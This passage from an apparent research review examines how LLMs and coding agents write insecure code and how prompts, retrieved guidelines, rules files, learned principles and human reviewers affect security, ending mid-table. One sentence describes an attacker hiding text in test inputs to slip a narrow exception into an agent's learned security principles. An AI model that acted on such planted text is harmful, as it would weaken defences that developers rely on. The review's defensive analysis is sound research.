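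| Guidance | Text added to the request (illustrative) | What the model still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| General request | "Write secure code." | What could go wrong and how to prevent it |
| Task-specific warning | "Avoid path traversal (CWE-22) and uploads of dangerous file types (CWE-434)." | How to prevent these two problems |
| Retrieved guideline | "Give each file a new random name, accept only JPEG and PNG content, and store it where the server cannot run it." | How to write these checks in this program |

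*Prompting Techniques for Secure Code Generation* (2024) used the general request "Generate secure Python code for the following task description". *RESCUE* (2025), a retrieval system, adds guidelines and an example of secure code to the prompt, and tells the model to consider whether they apply before using them.

A clearer description of the task may also help, even if it never mentions security. Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?*, wrote four prompts for each of 165 Python tasks, ranging from an expert engineer's precise description to a novice's vague one. The vaguer the prompt, the more often the models wrote insecure code. Some of this effect may come from implicit security advice in the more precise prompts, which included details such as parameter validation, often a defence against attacks, that the vaguer prompts left out. Still, a domain expert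 who describes exactly what the software should accept may improve its security without knowing how attacks work.

### Naming the danger

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation*, tested task-specific warnings with a system called BRACE. Before any code is written, BRACE sends the task to Gemma-4-31B, an open-weight model from Google, which lists the weaknesses that could arise. It then discards any that aren't in the CWE catalogue and adds the official descriptions and remedies for the rest to the prompt. People wrote the catalogue, but no expert chose the warnings for each task.

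The main result is a "safe code rate" of 91.2% with BRACE, compared with 33.9% for a general security request. Both figures are averages over C++, Java and Python for four small open-weight models from 2025: Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B, Gemma-3-4B and Gemma-3-12B. In Python alone, the rate ranged across the models from 18% to 28% with the general request and from 91% to 99% with BRACE.

Xu and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, to judge whether each program was safe. It agreed with human labels on 84% of 142 generated Python programs, which is accurate enough to detect a large improvement but not to establish a rate of 91.2%. Programs could also count as safe even if they didn't work.

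The tasks came from a dataset called CyberNative, and some explicitly required something dangerous. One was to copy a text into a space of ten characters using strcpy, a C function that doesn't check whether the text fits, so a model that followed the instruction exactly would fail. Such requests do occur, but they make the benefit of a specific warning look larger than it would be on most tasks.

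Xu and colleagues also ran tests that are closer to real use.

| Models | What counts as success | No guidance | General request | BRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four small open-weight models | Classifier judges the program safe (CyberNative) | – | 33.9% | 91.2% |
| Six commercial models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol (August 2026) | Classifier judges the program safe (CyberNative) | 21.8% | 84.3% | 95.4% |
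| Six open-weight models | At least one of ten programs works and passes security tests (CWEval) | 49.7% | 61.9% | 69.6% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Application works and withstands attacks (BaxBench) | 33.8% | 37.3% | 42.2% |

BRACE's gain over a general request for secure code shrinks from 57 percentage points to 11 with the commercial models, 8 on CWEval and 5 on BaxBench. A general request might give a team with a strong current model much of the benefit, though Xu and colleagues switched off the commercial models' optional reasoning. On BaxBench, BRACE also reduced the share of working applications from 65.9% without guidance to 62.0%.

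In control experiments, the safe code rate on CyberNative fell from 91.2% to 44.2% when the software replaced Gemma's choices with random CWE entries. When it kept the right entries but gave only their numbers and names, with no description or remedy, the rate was still 88.0%. The models seem to have known the defences but needed a reminder of which one mattered. This fits Firouzi and Ghafari's observation that a few words about open redirects led GPT-4o to repair its code.

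It also suggests that experts should keep their warnings short. The rate was highest with three to five entries per task. With 100 entries in the prompt, it fell below 40% in C++.

Xu and colleagues didn't compare Gemma with a human expert. On CWEval, Gemma's first three choices included the exact weakness that the benchmark tested for in 58% of tasks, so there may be room for an expert to do better. A security expert could probably write three warnings for a task in a minute or two, so the comparison wouldn't take much of the expert's time. BRACE gives its warnings before the model has chosen how to write the program, so they can cover only dangers that are foreseeable from the task description. An expert's warnings at that stage would have the same limitation.

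### Retrieving a written guideline

A guideline can describe a defence that the model hasn't learned, or prompt it to use one that it has. In *Retrieve, Refine, or Both?* (2025), Tony, Iannone and Scandariato compared retrieved guidelines with self-criticism. According to Firouzi and Ghafari's survey, they tested models from the OpenAI GPT, Google Gemini and DeepSeek Coder families on Python tasks from LLMSecEval, and evaluated the generated code with CodeQL and Bandit.

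Retrieval and self-criticism produced code of similar security, but retrieval took considerably less time and fewer tokens. Using both reduced insecure code further and used only slightly more resources than self-criticism alone. Self-criticism was a strong baseline, because Tony, Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues (2025) had found it especially effective among the prompting techniques they tested. A retrieved guideline can also help with flaws the model would overlook in its own draft. The result doesn't cover weaknesses that CodeQL and Bandit can't detect.

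How the expert words a guideline also matters. *SCGAgent* (2025) describes an agent that uses handwritten guidelines, partly based on the CERT secure coding standards. The agent drafts the code and some tests, predicts which CWE types the draft might contain, and looks up the matching guidelines. It checks whether each one is relevant, revises the code and runs the tests again.

The guidelines tell the model to use a safe method every time, without first deciding whether the code is dangerous in context. For the upload function, "always give the file a new name" is easier to follow than "reject dangerous names", because the model doesn't have to think of every name an attacker might try.

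### How specific the guidance has to be

Guo, Patir and colleagues (2026), in *PRECEPT*, measured the effect of giving coding agents the same security knowledge in more and less specific forms. The three agents, Codex, Claude Code and Qwen Code, all ran on the open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Each Python task had one test for function and one for security, and a run counted as vulnerable if the code worked but failed the security test.

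The examples in the table are for one task, a cache that an attacker could fill until the server runs out of memory. The published principles come from OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes free security guidance.

| Guidance | What it told the agent about the cache | Vulnerable runs, all tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 27.5% |
| One-line reminder | Follow best practices for security | 25.3% |
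| All 218 OWASP principles | Many general rules, such as "Validate data length" | 24.2% |
| Relevant OWASP principles, chosen by hand | Three general rules about the range and length of data | 23.3% |
| Principle restated for this class of code | Limit both the number of stored entries and the size of each | 16.7% |
| Guidance written for this task | Refuse new data when the cache reaches a fixed maximum | 6.9% |
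| Description of the correct solution | The exact limits in the reference solution | 8.1% |

Only the last three kinds of guidance reduced vulnerabilities by more than chance would explain. Even when the researchers picked the right OWASP principles by hand, the agents usually failed to turn them into the check the code needed.

This seems to conflict with BRACE, where the name of a weakness was nearly enough. The difference may be that a CWE name, such as "allocation of resources without limits", identifies a danger, whereas "validate data length" is a general habit that doesn't mention memory running out. This explanation is tentative because the two experiments also used different tasks and different ways of judging safety.

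Experts probably use their time best by restating a principle for a class of code. Guidance for a single task works better, but someone has to know the vulnerability in advance and write new text for every task, whereas a rule about limiting what users can store applies to many programs. Ideally, the notes in Firouzi and Ghafari's proposed store would also be written for classes of code.

### Rules files in the repository

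A rules file is a text file, often called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that a coding agent loads at the start of every session. An expert can write it once, and it applies even when the developer hasn't thought about security.

In August 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) published a guide to writing instruction files for AI code assistants. The guide recommends concise, specific and actionable instructions that cover application security, the safety of outside software packages, and points specific to the platform or language (OpenSSF, 2025). In *New OpenSSF Guidance on AI Code Assistant Instructions*, Balter and Wheeler (2025) explain that OpenSSF wrote the guide because models have learned from a lot of insecure code and their output depends heavily on what the user asks for. The Stack reports that OpenSSF doesn't generally recommend telling the model to act as a security expert,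 although prompt engineers often suggest such roles in other fields.

Project CodeGuard, which Cisco started, is another published set of security rules for coding agents. The Cloud Security Alliance offers a framework for teams writing their own rules for the Cursor editor. The Alliance recommends that each rule state, among other things, its security goal and what must not happen.

These recommendations for writing rules are reasonable, but they are not evidence that agents write safer code when given the rules. Guo and colleagues ran the closest independent test. They collected published principles from OWASP, language guides and other expert sources, and gave each agent an index to them in its AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md file. The prompt told the agent to read the relevant documents before writing any code.

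| Agent, on 129 Python tasks | Working and secure, no guidance | With a one-line reminder | With published principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 41.7% | 41.9% | 42.5% |
| Claude Code | 36.9% | 39.1% | 41.5% |
| Qwen Code | 36.9% | 39.0% | 40.7% |

None of these gains was statistically significant. The experiment used principles written for human developers. OpenSSF's guide for AI assistants and the CodeGuard rules, which it didn't test, might do better because they were written for models. The result is still a reason for a team to test its own file, for example by giving the agent twenty past tasks with and without the file and running the same security tests on both sets of code.

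A team can also have the agent request rules for each task. In *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026), the agent sends the task and a risk level to a tool, which returns a set of security requirements. One prompt tells a model to keep only the requirements that apply and to explain why it left out the others. An expert could then check that short explanation.

### Principles that an agent builds up

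Guo and colleagues found that coding agents don't reliably avoid repeating a vulnerability they have just fixed. After seeing a failing security test, the agents fixed the code in 85.7% of cases. In a new session, they introduced the same type of vulnerability in 26.7% of runs, about as often as agents that had never seen the earlier failure.

None of the agents saved the lesson without being told to. When told to write down what they had learned, they did so in 28 of 36 cases, but 13 of those notes were about specific functions or fields in the task they had fixed. The notes helped with variations of the same task but had no clear effect on other tasks with the same weakness.

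Guo and colleagues built PRECEPT to produce more general lessons. It starts with the published principles and improves them in a loop:

1. The agent works on 507 training tasks that have tests for function and security.
2. Copies of the same model study the failures. They look for a principle that is missing, that the agent never read, that it applied wrongly, or that was so strict that valid input stopped working.
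3. They draft a revision that covers a class of code, including what must remain allowed.
4. The agent runs the tasks again with the revision, and the software compares the results with fresh runs without it. The software keeps the revision if the tests indicate better code and the share of working programs stays above a fixed limit.

The principle on redirects was so general in its published form that the agent's code redirected visitors to any address. A later version included a check, but the check accepted "//evil.com", which browsers treat as an address on another site, so it needed another revision. With the final set of principles, 99% of Codex's working programs for redirect tasks were secure, compared with 80% without guidance.

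Across the 129 test tasks, 97.1–98.5% of the agents' working programs were secure, up from about 80–82%. But the agents wrote working programs in only about half of their runs. The share of runs that produced working and secure code rose from 37–42% to 48–51%.

No person checks the principles before the agent uses them. The models that analyse failures can reject a revision, but only test results can get one accepted. People contribute indirectly, through the published principles and the tests. In a preliminary run, Guo and colleagues tried starting principles written by a model, and the agent did worse than with no guidance because it learned to reject valid input. This was only one run, but it suggests that the expert-written ones were useful.

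A human reviewer might catch mistakes that the tests miss. Following one learned principle, the agent filled in templates with Python's str.format function, which treats double braces specially, so "Hello, {{name}}!" became "Hello, {Alice}!". On the command-injection tasks, 72% of the runs in which Codex had read this principle failed their functional tests, compared with 33% of the other runs. Guo and colleagues also warn that an attacker could hide text in the test inputs to get a narrow exception added to an otherwise useful principle. The software would accept the exception if no test covered it.

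An expert could read every accepted change in little time and for a small fraction of the total cost. The three main runs produced 47 accepted versions of the principles in total, while each run required at least 35,600 executions of the coding agent. Nobody has measured how many bad changes an expert would catch.

### Constraints on what the model can write

A model may ignore any guidance in its prompt. Constrained decoding removes that choice by changing the probabilities from which the model picks its next token:

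new probability of a permitted token = old probability ÷ total probability of all permitted tokens

new probability of a forbidden token = 0

Suppose the model is about to write the name under which the upload function will save the photo. It gives the customer's original file name a probability of 60%, a new random name 30%, and other permitted choices 10%. (For simplicity, each choice counts as one token here.) If a rule forbids the original name at that point, its probability drops to zero, however high it was, and the random name rises to 75% and the other choices to 25%.

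Checking code during generation is difficult because the program isn't finished. A line that reads the customer's file name isn't a flaw if the next line replaces the name, and a safe program might need the original name to show to the customer later. A rule that forbids reading the name would exclude these safe programs. If the software instead waits to check until the program saves the file, it has to trace where the name came from, and the function that cleans the name may not exist yet.

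Livshits makes the same point about untrusted input in general, since code that hasn't yet cleaned the input may still do so later. He therefore prefers diffusion models, which draft a whole program and refine it instead of writing one token after another. Software could then check a rule against the complete draft. Lunghi and colleagues' Steering method checks the code line by line, a compromise between judging single tokens and waiting for the finished program.

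A related experiment gives some idea of how hard this is in practice. Xu and colleagues tested CoSec, which influences the choice of tokens without strictly forbidding any. A small model trained on secure code runs beside the main model. The software accepts the main model's token only if:

P(main model's token) ÷ P(security model's preferred token) > 0.3

If the main model gives its token a probability of 20% and the security model gives its own choice 90%, the ratio is 0.22 and CoSec rejects the token. On CyberNative, CoSec had a safe code rate of 33.3%, no better than the 33.9% for a general request for secure code. The security model was old and had only 350 million parameters, so a stronger one might do better. This result doesn't show how well hard rules would work.

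A hard constraint can make a task impossible if the rule is wrong for that task. The models that removed a required network address in response to Semgrep's feedback could have kept the address. If a hard constraint had forbidden it, they could not have completed the task. An expert would therefore have to check where a rule applies before the team enforces it.

### Rules that depend on one application

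The upload function could follow all the guidance above and still have a serious flaw. For example, it might lack an authorisation check, so that any logged-in customer could see other people's photos by changing the number at the end of a photo's address. A general rule can require the model to check who is allowed to open a file, but it can't specify who that is. Perhaps only the customer and the returns department should see the photo, or the manufacturer may need it too.

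Guo and colleagues' Python tasks provide almost no evidence on this point. On the ten tasks about missing authorisation, Codex wrote secure code every time without guidance. On the ten tasks about incorrect authorisation, it never produced a working program, with or without guidance.

In a test on real projects, Codex attempted 48 feature requests from SusVibes, and 6.9% of its runs produced code that worked and was secure. With the published principles the figure was 5.6%, and with the principles that PRECEPT had learned on the Python tasks it was again 6.9%. Training PRECEPT on other SusVibes projects didn't help either.

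The researchers examined 30 tasks on which the code worked but was insecure. About half required knowledge of how the project enforces security, such as the permission rules in Wagtail, a system for managing website content. In another project, Jinja, Codex followed the general principle of cleaning the values it inserted into a web page, but the vulnerability was in the names attached to those values, where a space could let an attacker add code.

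Missing knowledge may not be the only explanation. Codex never opened any of the guidance on 10 of the 30 tasks, and on most of the others it read the guidance before its first edit and didn't return to it. Specific warnings may not be enough in large projects either. Kadam notes that the SusVibes paper found most working solutions insecure even when the request included hints about the vulnerability.

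A domain expert at the shop could supply the missing rule in one sentence: "Only the customer who requested the return and the returns staff may open its photos." A test could then log in as a different customer and try to open one of the photos. But someone first has to notice that the shop needs this rule. If nobody does before the model starts writing the code, the next opportunity is when a person reviews it.

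## Experiments with human developers and reviewers

The developer working with the assistant or a reviewer reading the finished change could notice a missing rule. Researchers have run experiments on both roles, mostly with people who can program but aren't security experts.

### Students with early assistants

Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, gave 47 people five short programming tasks, each with a security risk. Thirty-three used an assistant based on Codex, an early OpenAI coding model, and 14 worked without one. Everyone could search the web and had up to two hours. Two thirds were undergraduates and 15% were professionals.

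| Task | Secure answers with the assistant | Secure answers without it |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a text (Python) | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message (Python) | 3% | 21% |
| Open files only inside one folder (Python) | 12% | 29% |
| Add a row to a database (JavaScript) | 36% | 50% |
| Turn a number into text (C) | 21% | 14% |

The assistant group did worse on four of the five tasks, but the groups were small. On the signing task, the 21% was three people and the 3% was one. When Perry and colleagues pooled the tasks and adjusted for participants' backgrounds, having the assistant roughly halved the odds of a secure answer, with a p-value of 0.056, just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Never having taken a security class had an effect of about the same size.

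In the file task, one participant correctly told the assistant not to open files outside the folder "/safedir" and still got a flawed function. It checked whether the path started with "/safedir", and the participant accepted it. ChatGPT made the same mistake in the function that CriticGPT later criticised. Participants who solved the task securely tended either to know already that they had to work out the file's real location first or to find this out on the web.

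People with the assistant also rated their answers as more secure, on average, than the other group did on every task. Within the assistant group, people with insecure answers trusted the assistant more than people with secure answers did. On the file task, their average trust ratings were 4.0 and 1.5, respectively. In 87% of the secure answers, the participant had made significant edits to the assistant's code.

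Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022), in *Lost at C*, reached a more reassuring conclusion. They gave 58 people, nearly all students, two weeks to write 11 functions for a shopping list in C, where memory errors are easy to make. Half the participants received suggestions from a less powerful Codex model as they typed.

Three of the researchers then read every program together, without knowing which group it came from. This took 22 hours, or about 21 minutes per program with all three present, which gives some idea of how long careful manual review takes for programs averaging roughly 250 to 280 lines.

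Sandoval and colleagues tested whether the assistant could have raised the rate of severe flaws per line by more than 10%. They took the 10% limit from medical research, where it is often the largest acceptable difference, and acknowledged that the choice is subjective. They could rule out a larger increase for functions that compiled (p = 0.04), but fell just short of doing so for functions that also passed basic tests (p = 0.06).

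A rate of flaws per line does not reflect how much code people write. Students with the assistant produced 204 functions that compiled, and those without it produced 139. The number of severe flaws per function was similar, at 2.2 with the assistant and 2.1 without it, but the totals were 451 and 290. The difference in how much the students completed was not statistically significant. If it is real, a reviewer would have about 56% more severe flaws to find in the code written with the assistant.

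Students in the assisted group typed 60% of their code themselves, and that code contained 63% of the flaws, so the model's suggestions were about as risky as the students' own code. Suggestions could still introduce errors that students then kept. For example, 24 students had programs that used memory after releasing it, and for 17 of them the first instance of this error came from a suggestion.

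### Why the results differ

The choice of tasks probably explains much of the difference. Perry and colleagues set one task in C, and it was the only one on which they found no sign that the assistant harmed security. Unaided students make so many memory errors in C that an imperfect assistant may not add to them. In the database task, by contrast, 36% of the people with the assistant wrote code open to SQL injection, compared with 7% of those without it.

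Sandoval and colleagues' assistant offered completions of at most 64 tokens inside the editor, while Perry and colleagues' participants used a separate window, where they could request a whole function and copy it. Someone who accepts a few lines at a time may stay more involved in the design, but neither experiment compared the two interfaces.

The two studies also measured security differently. One counted flaws per line of code, and the other judged whether each answer was secure. An extra safe line lowers the number of flaws per line, but it doesn't make an insecure answer secure. Both results could therefore be correct for their own tasks.

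In a third experiment, Asare and colleagues studied 25 students and professionals who used GitHub Copilot. Copilot improved security only on the more complex problems, according to the summary in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026).

### Professional developers with Copilot

Mousavi and colleagues ran a newer experiment with 44 professional developers hired through Freelancer. Each developer wrote one Java program with Copilot and another without any AI tool. Copilot used GPT-4o, so the results are a better guide to how people behave than to what current models can write.

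One task was to set up a connection using TLS, the encryption behind secure websites. The other used OAuth, which lets a program read someone's Gmail account without learning the password. The researchers told everyone that they would evaluate security as well as function.

| Result, 22 developers in each group | Without Copilot | With Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Working TLS programs | 22 | 22 |
| Average time, TLS | 26 minutes | 14 minutes |
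| Working OAuth programs | 10 | 20 |
| Average time, OAuth | 62 minutes | 23 minutes |
| Fully secure programs, either task | 0 | 0 |

Copilot doubled the number of working OAuth programs and cut the time taken by almost two thirds. It had no significant effect on security, so it also doubled the number of OAuth programs that worked but were insecure. A final reviewer most needs to catch these programs, because nothing in their normal behaviour would make the developer suspicious.

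"Fully secure" was a strict standard because a single gap failed a program, but some of the gaps were serious. None of the 44 TLS programs checked that the server's name matched the name on its certificate, so an attacker with a valid certificate for another site could intercept the connection. None of the OAuth programs included the random "state" value that ties a login to the user's session.

The developers rarely asked Copilot about security. Seven mentioned security in a prompt, but five had copied the wording from the task description. One of the other two asked for a security review, received several recommendations and finished without acting on them. The other told Copilot that it was a security expert. Copilot's first answer to that developer contained all three TLS flaws the researchers found in the experiment, including code that trusted any certificate. Copilot corrected the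 certificate code when the developer asked it to double-check the security.

Mousavi and colleagues then added a prompt to the end of 38 saved chats, asking Copilot to review the code and improve it according to security best practices. Copilot fixed 13 of 14 cases in which the program could use an outdated version of TLS. It added the missing name check in 42% of cases and recommended it in 45% of the others. It never mentioned the missing "state" value. The general request therefore helped, but someone still had to know about the remaining flaws.

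Few developers seemed aware of those flaws. When asked after each task whether they had solved it securely, they said no in only 11 of 88 cases, and Copilot made no significant difference to their answers. Perry and colleagues' finding that an assistant makes people more confident may not apply to professionals, who were overconfident in this study with or without one.

By contrast, the two security researchers who graded the programs agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.97. They worked from a list of known mistakes with these libraries. A developer with the same list might have found many of the gaps, although the experiment didn't test this.

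### Asking reviewers to look for security flaws

In final review, someone who didn't write the code checks it. The basic evidence on how well such reviewers find vulnerabilities comes from human-written code, and most of that evidence predates current assistants.

In a study published in 2013, 30 hired developers reviewed a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. Nobody found all seven, and more experienced developers weren't necessarily more accurate. People who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones, so a reviewer who seems unusually good at finding flaws may also take up more of the team's time with false alarms. *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022) cites an earlier argument that manual review could be impractical because finding a vulnerability takes several reviewers.

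Reviewers sometimes miss flaws because they aren't thinking about security. Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, tested this with 150 people, of whom 71% had at least three years of professional experience and 65% reviewed code daily. Each person reviewed a code change containing two vulnerabilities, an error message that revealed sensitive information and an unsafe cryptographic algorithm. The researchers told everyone to assume that the code compiled and passed its tests.

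The researchers divided the participants into four groups. The first received no special instructions. The second was told that the researchers were interested in security issues and read a definition of a vulnerability. The third also had to work through a security checklist based on one from OWASP. The fourth had a shorter checklist, tailored to the change and to the flaws in it.

Reviewers told in a single sentence to focus on security were eight times as likely to detect the vulnerabilities. But the instruction doesn't make review reliable. If one reviewer in 12 would find a flaw without it, an eightfold increase would still leave a third of reviewers missing the flaw.

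Neither checklist produced a significant further improvement. This is surprising for the tailored one, which covered the flaws in the code under review. Perhaps the instruction had already helped most of the people who knew enough to recognise the flaws, and a checklist couldn't replace that knowledge. The result doesn't rule out a small benefit, or a larger one for flaws that reviewers are less likely to think of, such as the missing OAuth value.

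Earlier experiments that Braz and colleagues describe fit the same explanation. Naiakshina and colleagues gave 40 computer science students a task that involved storing passwords. None of the 20 who were told nothing about security stored the passwords securely, while 12 of the 20 who were asked for a secure solution achieved some level of security. In a code review experiment, Braz and other researchers found that many developers missed a common, easily detected vulnerability, but a significant number of them found it once they knew it was there.

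For the online shop, the easiest improvement would be to ask for a security review on every change that touches logins, payments or uploads. Braz and colleagues' participants each reviewed only one change, which did contain vulnerabilities. A reviewer who has already read 50 harmless changes may respond less to the same request.

### When reviewers think a model wrote the code

Automation bias could make people read generated code less carefully. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) used eye tracking to test whether labelling code as AI-generated changes how people read it. They asked 32 software practitioners from 20 organisations to review four Python files of about 77 lines each. The researchers had added faults to the files and labelled some passages as the work of "CodeForgeAI", a fictional assistant, although people had written all of the code.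 Some participants saw a given passage with the label and others saw it without, so the researchers could separate the effect of the label from the quality of the code.

People spent longer looking at labelled code, though the difference was negligible for very short passages. On one six-line passage, the label added about five seconds to an average of 15. On a more complex 25-line passage, it added about 15 seconds, an increase of 60%.

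The researchers also measured how far participants' eyes jumped between points. Short jumps suggest detailed reading, and long ones suggest skimming. The label made no difference to the length of the jumps, although many participants said they had reviewed the labelled code more thoroughly. Khojah and colleagues conclude that people took more time but were no more thorough.

This is some evidence against the simplest form of automation bias, in which people barely look at what a machine has written. It doesn't show whether participants caught more flaws, because the researchers deliberately didn't measure that. The extra time may have been useful even though the jumps were no shorter. Khojah and colleagues cite an earlier eye-tracking study in which people who looked longer at faulty code found more bugs. The participants also knew their eyes were being tracked, which probably discouraged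 skimming.

In interviews, 12 of the 32 participants said that they looked for different things in labelled code. Those who distrusted AI paid more attention to whether the logic was right, while those who trusted it more expected few logical errors and concentrated on readability and style. This suggests a risk that a reviewer who trusts AI might spend an extra minute on the password-reset page improving variable names rather than checking the logic.

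Fourteen participants used the prompt, which the label displayed above the code. Some treated it as the specification and repeatedly compared the code with it. This is a sensible way to catch a misunderstanding, but it can't reveal a rule that is missing from the prompt. If the shop's developer forgot to specify who may open a customer's photos, code that lets everyone open them would still match the prompt.

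Labels may also draw attention away from the code. Khojah and colleagues describe an experiment by Bertram and colleagues in which reviewers shifted their gaze from the code to the tests when they believed a machine had produced the change. Focusing on the tests would be a poor way to find a flaw in a redirect check that passes all of them.

### Reviewers who start from AI comments

A team can also give the reviewer a list of problems that a model has already found. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano et al., 2024) compared this with ordinary review in an experiment with 29 professional developers. In the assisted condition, the developers started from a review written by ChatGPT Plus. They could delete or reword its comments and add their own.

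The developers accepted most of the issues that ChatGPT raised. With its help they reported more low-severity issues, but the number of more serious issues did not differ significantly. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) describes the assistance as counterproductive because the reviewers concentrated on the places ChatGPT had pointed to and overlooked problems elsewhere.

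Suppose a code change has ten flaws. A reviewer working alone finds five, and a model finds four. If the reviewer searches just as carefully with the model's list in hand, and the two don't tend to find the same flaws, they should find seven together, because the reviewer would add half of the six that the model missed. But if the reviewer only checks the places on the list, they find four together, one fewer than the reviewer would have found alone, even though all the model's comments were correct.

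The reviewers could assess each comment properly and still miss a flaw, because the list of comments had determined where they looked. This differs from blindly accepting a machine's output, and asking the reviewers to be more sceptical of the comments wouldn't solve it. The contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques had a similar problem, since their edited reviews were no more complete than CriticGPT's own.

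A team could avoid the problem by showing reviewers the model's comments only after they have read the change. This would take some extra time, because reviewers would write down problems that the model had also found. It would also need testing, because reviewers might read less carefully if they knew the comments were coming.

Tufano and colleagues studied code quality in general, and ChatGPT has improved since 2024. A better model would point to more of the places that need attention, so a reviewer who followed it would miss fewer problems. But a reviewer who has often seen the model be right may also be less inclined to search for the flaw it missed. The experiment can't show which effect would be larger with a current model.

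### What a second reviewer adds

Firouzi and Ghafari's framework requires at least two experts. How much the second one adds depends on whether the two tend to miss the same flaws:

P(both miss a flaw) = m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

Here m is the probability that one reviewer misses the flaw, and the formula assumes that both reviewers have the same m. The correlation ρ is 0 if their misses are independent and 1 if they always miss the same flaws.

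If two reviewers each miss half of the flaws independently, the share that both miss is 0.5², or 25%. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, that share rises to 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.25, or 37.5%, and the second reviewer finds only a quarter of what the first one missed, instead of half.

Two reviewers' misses can be correlated even if the reviewers never talk to each other, because some flaws are harder to see. Suppose half of the flaws are easy and each reviewer misses 10% of them, while the other half are hard and each reviewer misses 90%. Each reviewer misses half of the flaws overall. Both miss 1% of the easy flaws and 81% of the hard ones, an average of 41%, so the correlation between their misses is 0.64.

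The table applies this to a team that reviews 40 changes a day, ten of which contain one flaw each. Each reviewer spends ten minutes on a change, so a second reviewer adds 6 hours 40 minutes of work a day. The first reviewer finds five flaws, which works out to 1 hour 20 minutes of review per flaw found.

| Correlation between misses (illustrative) | Flaws that both miss | Extra flaws the second reviewer finds | Second reviewer's time per extra flaw |
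|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 2.5 | 2 h 40 min |
| 0.25 | 31% | 1.9 | 3 h 33 min |
| 0.5 | 37.5% | 1.25 | 5 h 20 min |
| 0.64 | 41% | 0.9 | 7 h 24 min |
| 1 | 50% | 0 | – |

The experiments don't report this correlation, but some of their results suggest it could be high. All 44 developers in Mousavi and colleagues' study left out the check of the server's name. They were writing code, and some might have noticed the omission if they had been reviewing someone else's program. Still, if nobody in a group thinks of a defence, a review by another member probably won't help much.

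It would make more sense to pair reviewers who know different things, such as a security expert and a payments expert. The team could also give them different instructions, such as telling one to look only for security flaws. Giving a single reviewer that instruction might even help more than adding a second reviewer. If it reduced the share of missed flaws from 50% to 30%, one instructed reviewer would miss fewer flaws than two uninstructed reviewers whose misses had a correlation of 0.5.

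The two reviewers should also work separately at first. If the second reads the first one's comments before looking at the code, the result could resemble Tufano and colleagues' experiment, with both people examining the same few places. The same applies when the first reviewer is a model. A model that misses different flaws from a person is useful, but much of that benefit is lost if the person just follows its list.

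A second reviewer also adds false alarms. If two reviewers each wrongly reject 10% of secure changes, their mistakes are independent, and either can block a change, the team will wrongly reject 19%. In METR's study, maintainers approved 68% of the human-written changes that their projects had already accepted. If two such maintainers objected independently, both would approve only 46%. A team may accept the extra false alarms for a login page, but probably not for a change to the colour of a button.

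### Whether developers will learn to review

Teams that depend on expert review will need new experts, many of whom will start as ordinary developers. An assistant could slow their learning if it does the work that would have taught them about a flaw. In Perry and colleagues' file task, some people learned from web searches how to check a path safely, and the researchers suggest that people with the assistant may have been less likely to search.

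An assistant could also teach developers about flaws in their code. When Mousavi and colleagues asked Copilot to review the saved programs, it sometimes pointed out the missing name check, so a developer who had made the same request might have learned about it. Neither experiment tested what people remembered afterwards, so they don't show whether the developers became better or worse at finding flaws by themselves.

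A direct test would have people complete a task with or without an assistant and then review new code without one. It would measure only short-term learning, so it couldn't predict how many good reviewers a company will have in ten years. That also depends on whom the company hires, what it trains them to do and how much code they still write. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) calls for controlled and workplace studies of automation bias, fatigue and skill development, especially among junior and mid-level reviewers.

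A team can check how well its own reviewers are doing before those studies are done. With their general consent, it could occasionally put a known flaw, such as the loose redirect check, into a practice pull request and record who finds it. Over a year, this would show whether newer developers are improving. If two people reviewed each practice change separately, the team would also learn how often both miss the same flaw.

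## Records from repositories and companies

Researchers can use a practice pull request to test whether reviewers notice a planted flaw. To study how people review code under real deadlines, they use the records of real pull requests, which include who opened the request, how long it stayed open, what reviewers wrote, whether anyone merged it, and whether a later change repaired or reversed it.

Suppose the online shop's reviewer approves the password-reset page with the loose redirect check. The record might show that a developer opened the pull request at 10:00, the reviewer approved it without comment at 10:20, and nobody changed the page for six months. A page with a strict check could leave the same record. Approval shows only that the reviewer saw no reason to block the change. The reviewer might have spent two of the 20 minutes reading the code and the other 18 in a meeting. A later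 repair or reversal would show that somebody noticed a problem, but the loose check causes no visible problem until an attacker exploits it.

### Security changes by coding agents

*Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) and *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues, 2026) use such records to study how maintainers treat security work by coding agents. They start from the same 33,596 pull requests, which five agents opened on GitHub, a website where developers share and review code. The agents were OpenAI Codex (a newer agent, not the early model of that name), Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code.

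The requests came from AIDev, a public dataset that identifies agents by their accounts, labels their platforms add, and information stored with the code. This method can miss code that a developer generated and submitted as their own. Nearly all the requests date from 2025, so the agents were weaker than those of October 2026.

Both groups searched titles and descriptions for security terms. Siddiq and colleagues found 2,598 matches, read them and kept 1,293. Rabbi and colleagues used a different list of terms, had a language model check 1,047 matches, and kept 675. They then checked a sample by hand, but their paper gives two different figures for the agreement between the two checkers, 0.79 and 0.62.

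In both studies, most security-related requests are meant to improve security, for example by adding a login check or updating a vulnerable package. The results therefore provide little evidence about ordinary features that happen to contain a flaw.

Maintainers had merged 61.5% of the closed requests in the larger set and 62% of those in the smaller one. Both sets come from the same data, so this agreement isn't independent confirmation. Siddiq and colleagues also collected 634 security-related requests by human developers from 198 of the 520 projects in which agents had done security work.

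| Pull requests | Merged, as a share of those closed | Median time until closed |
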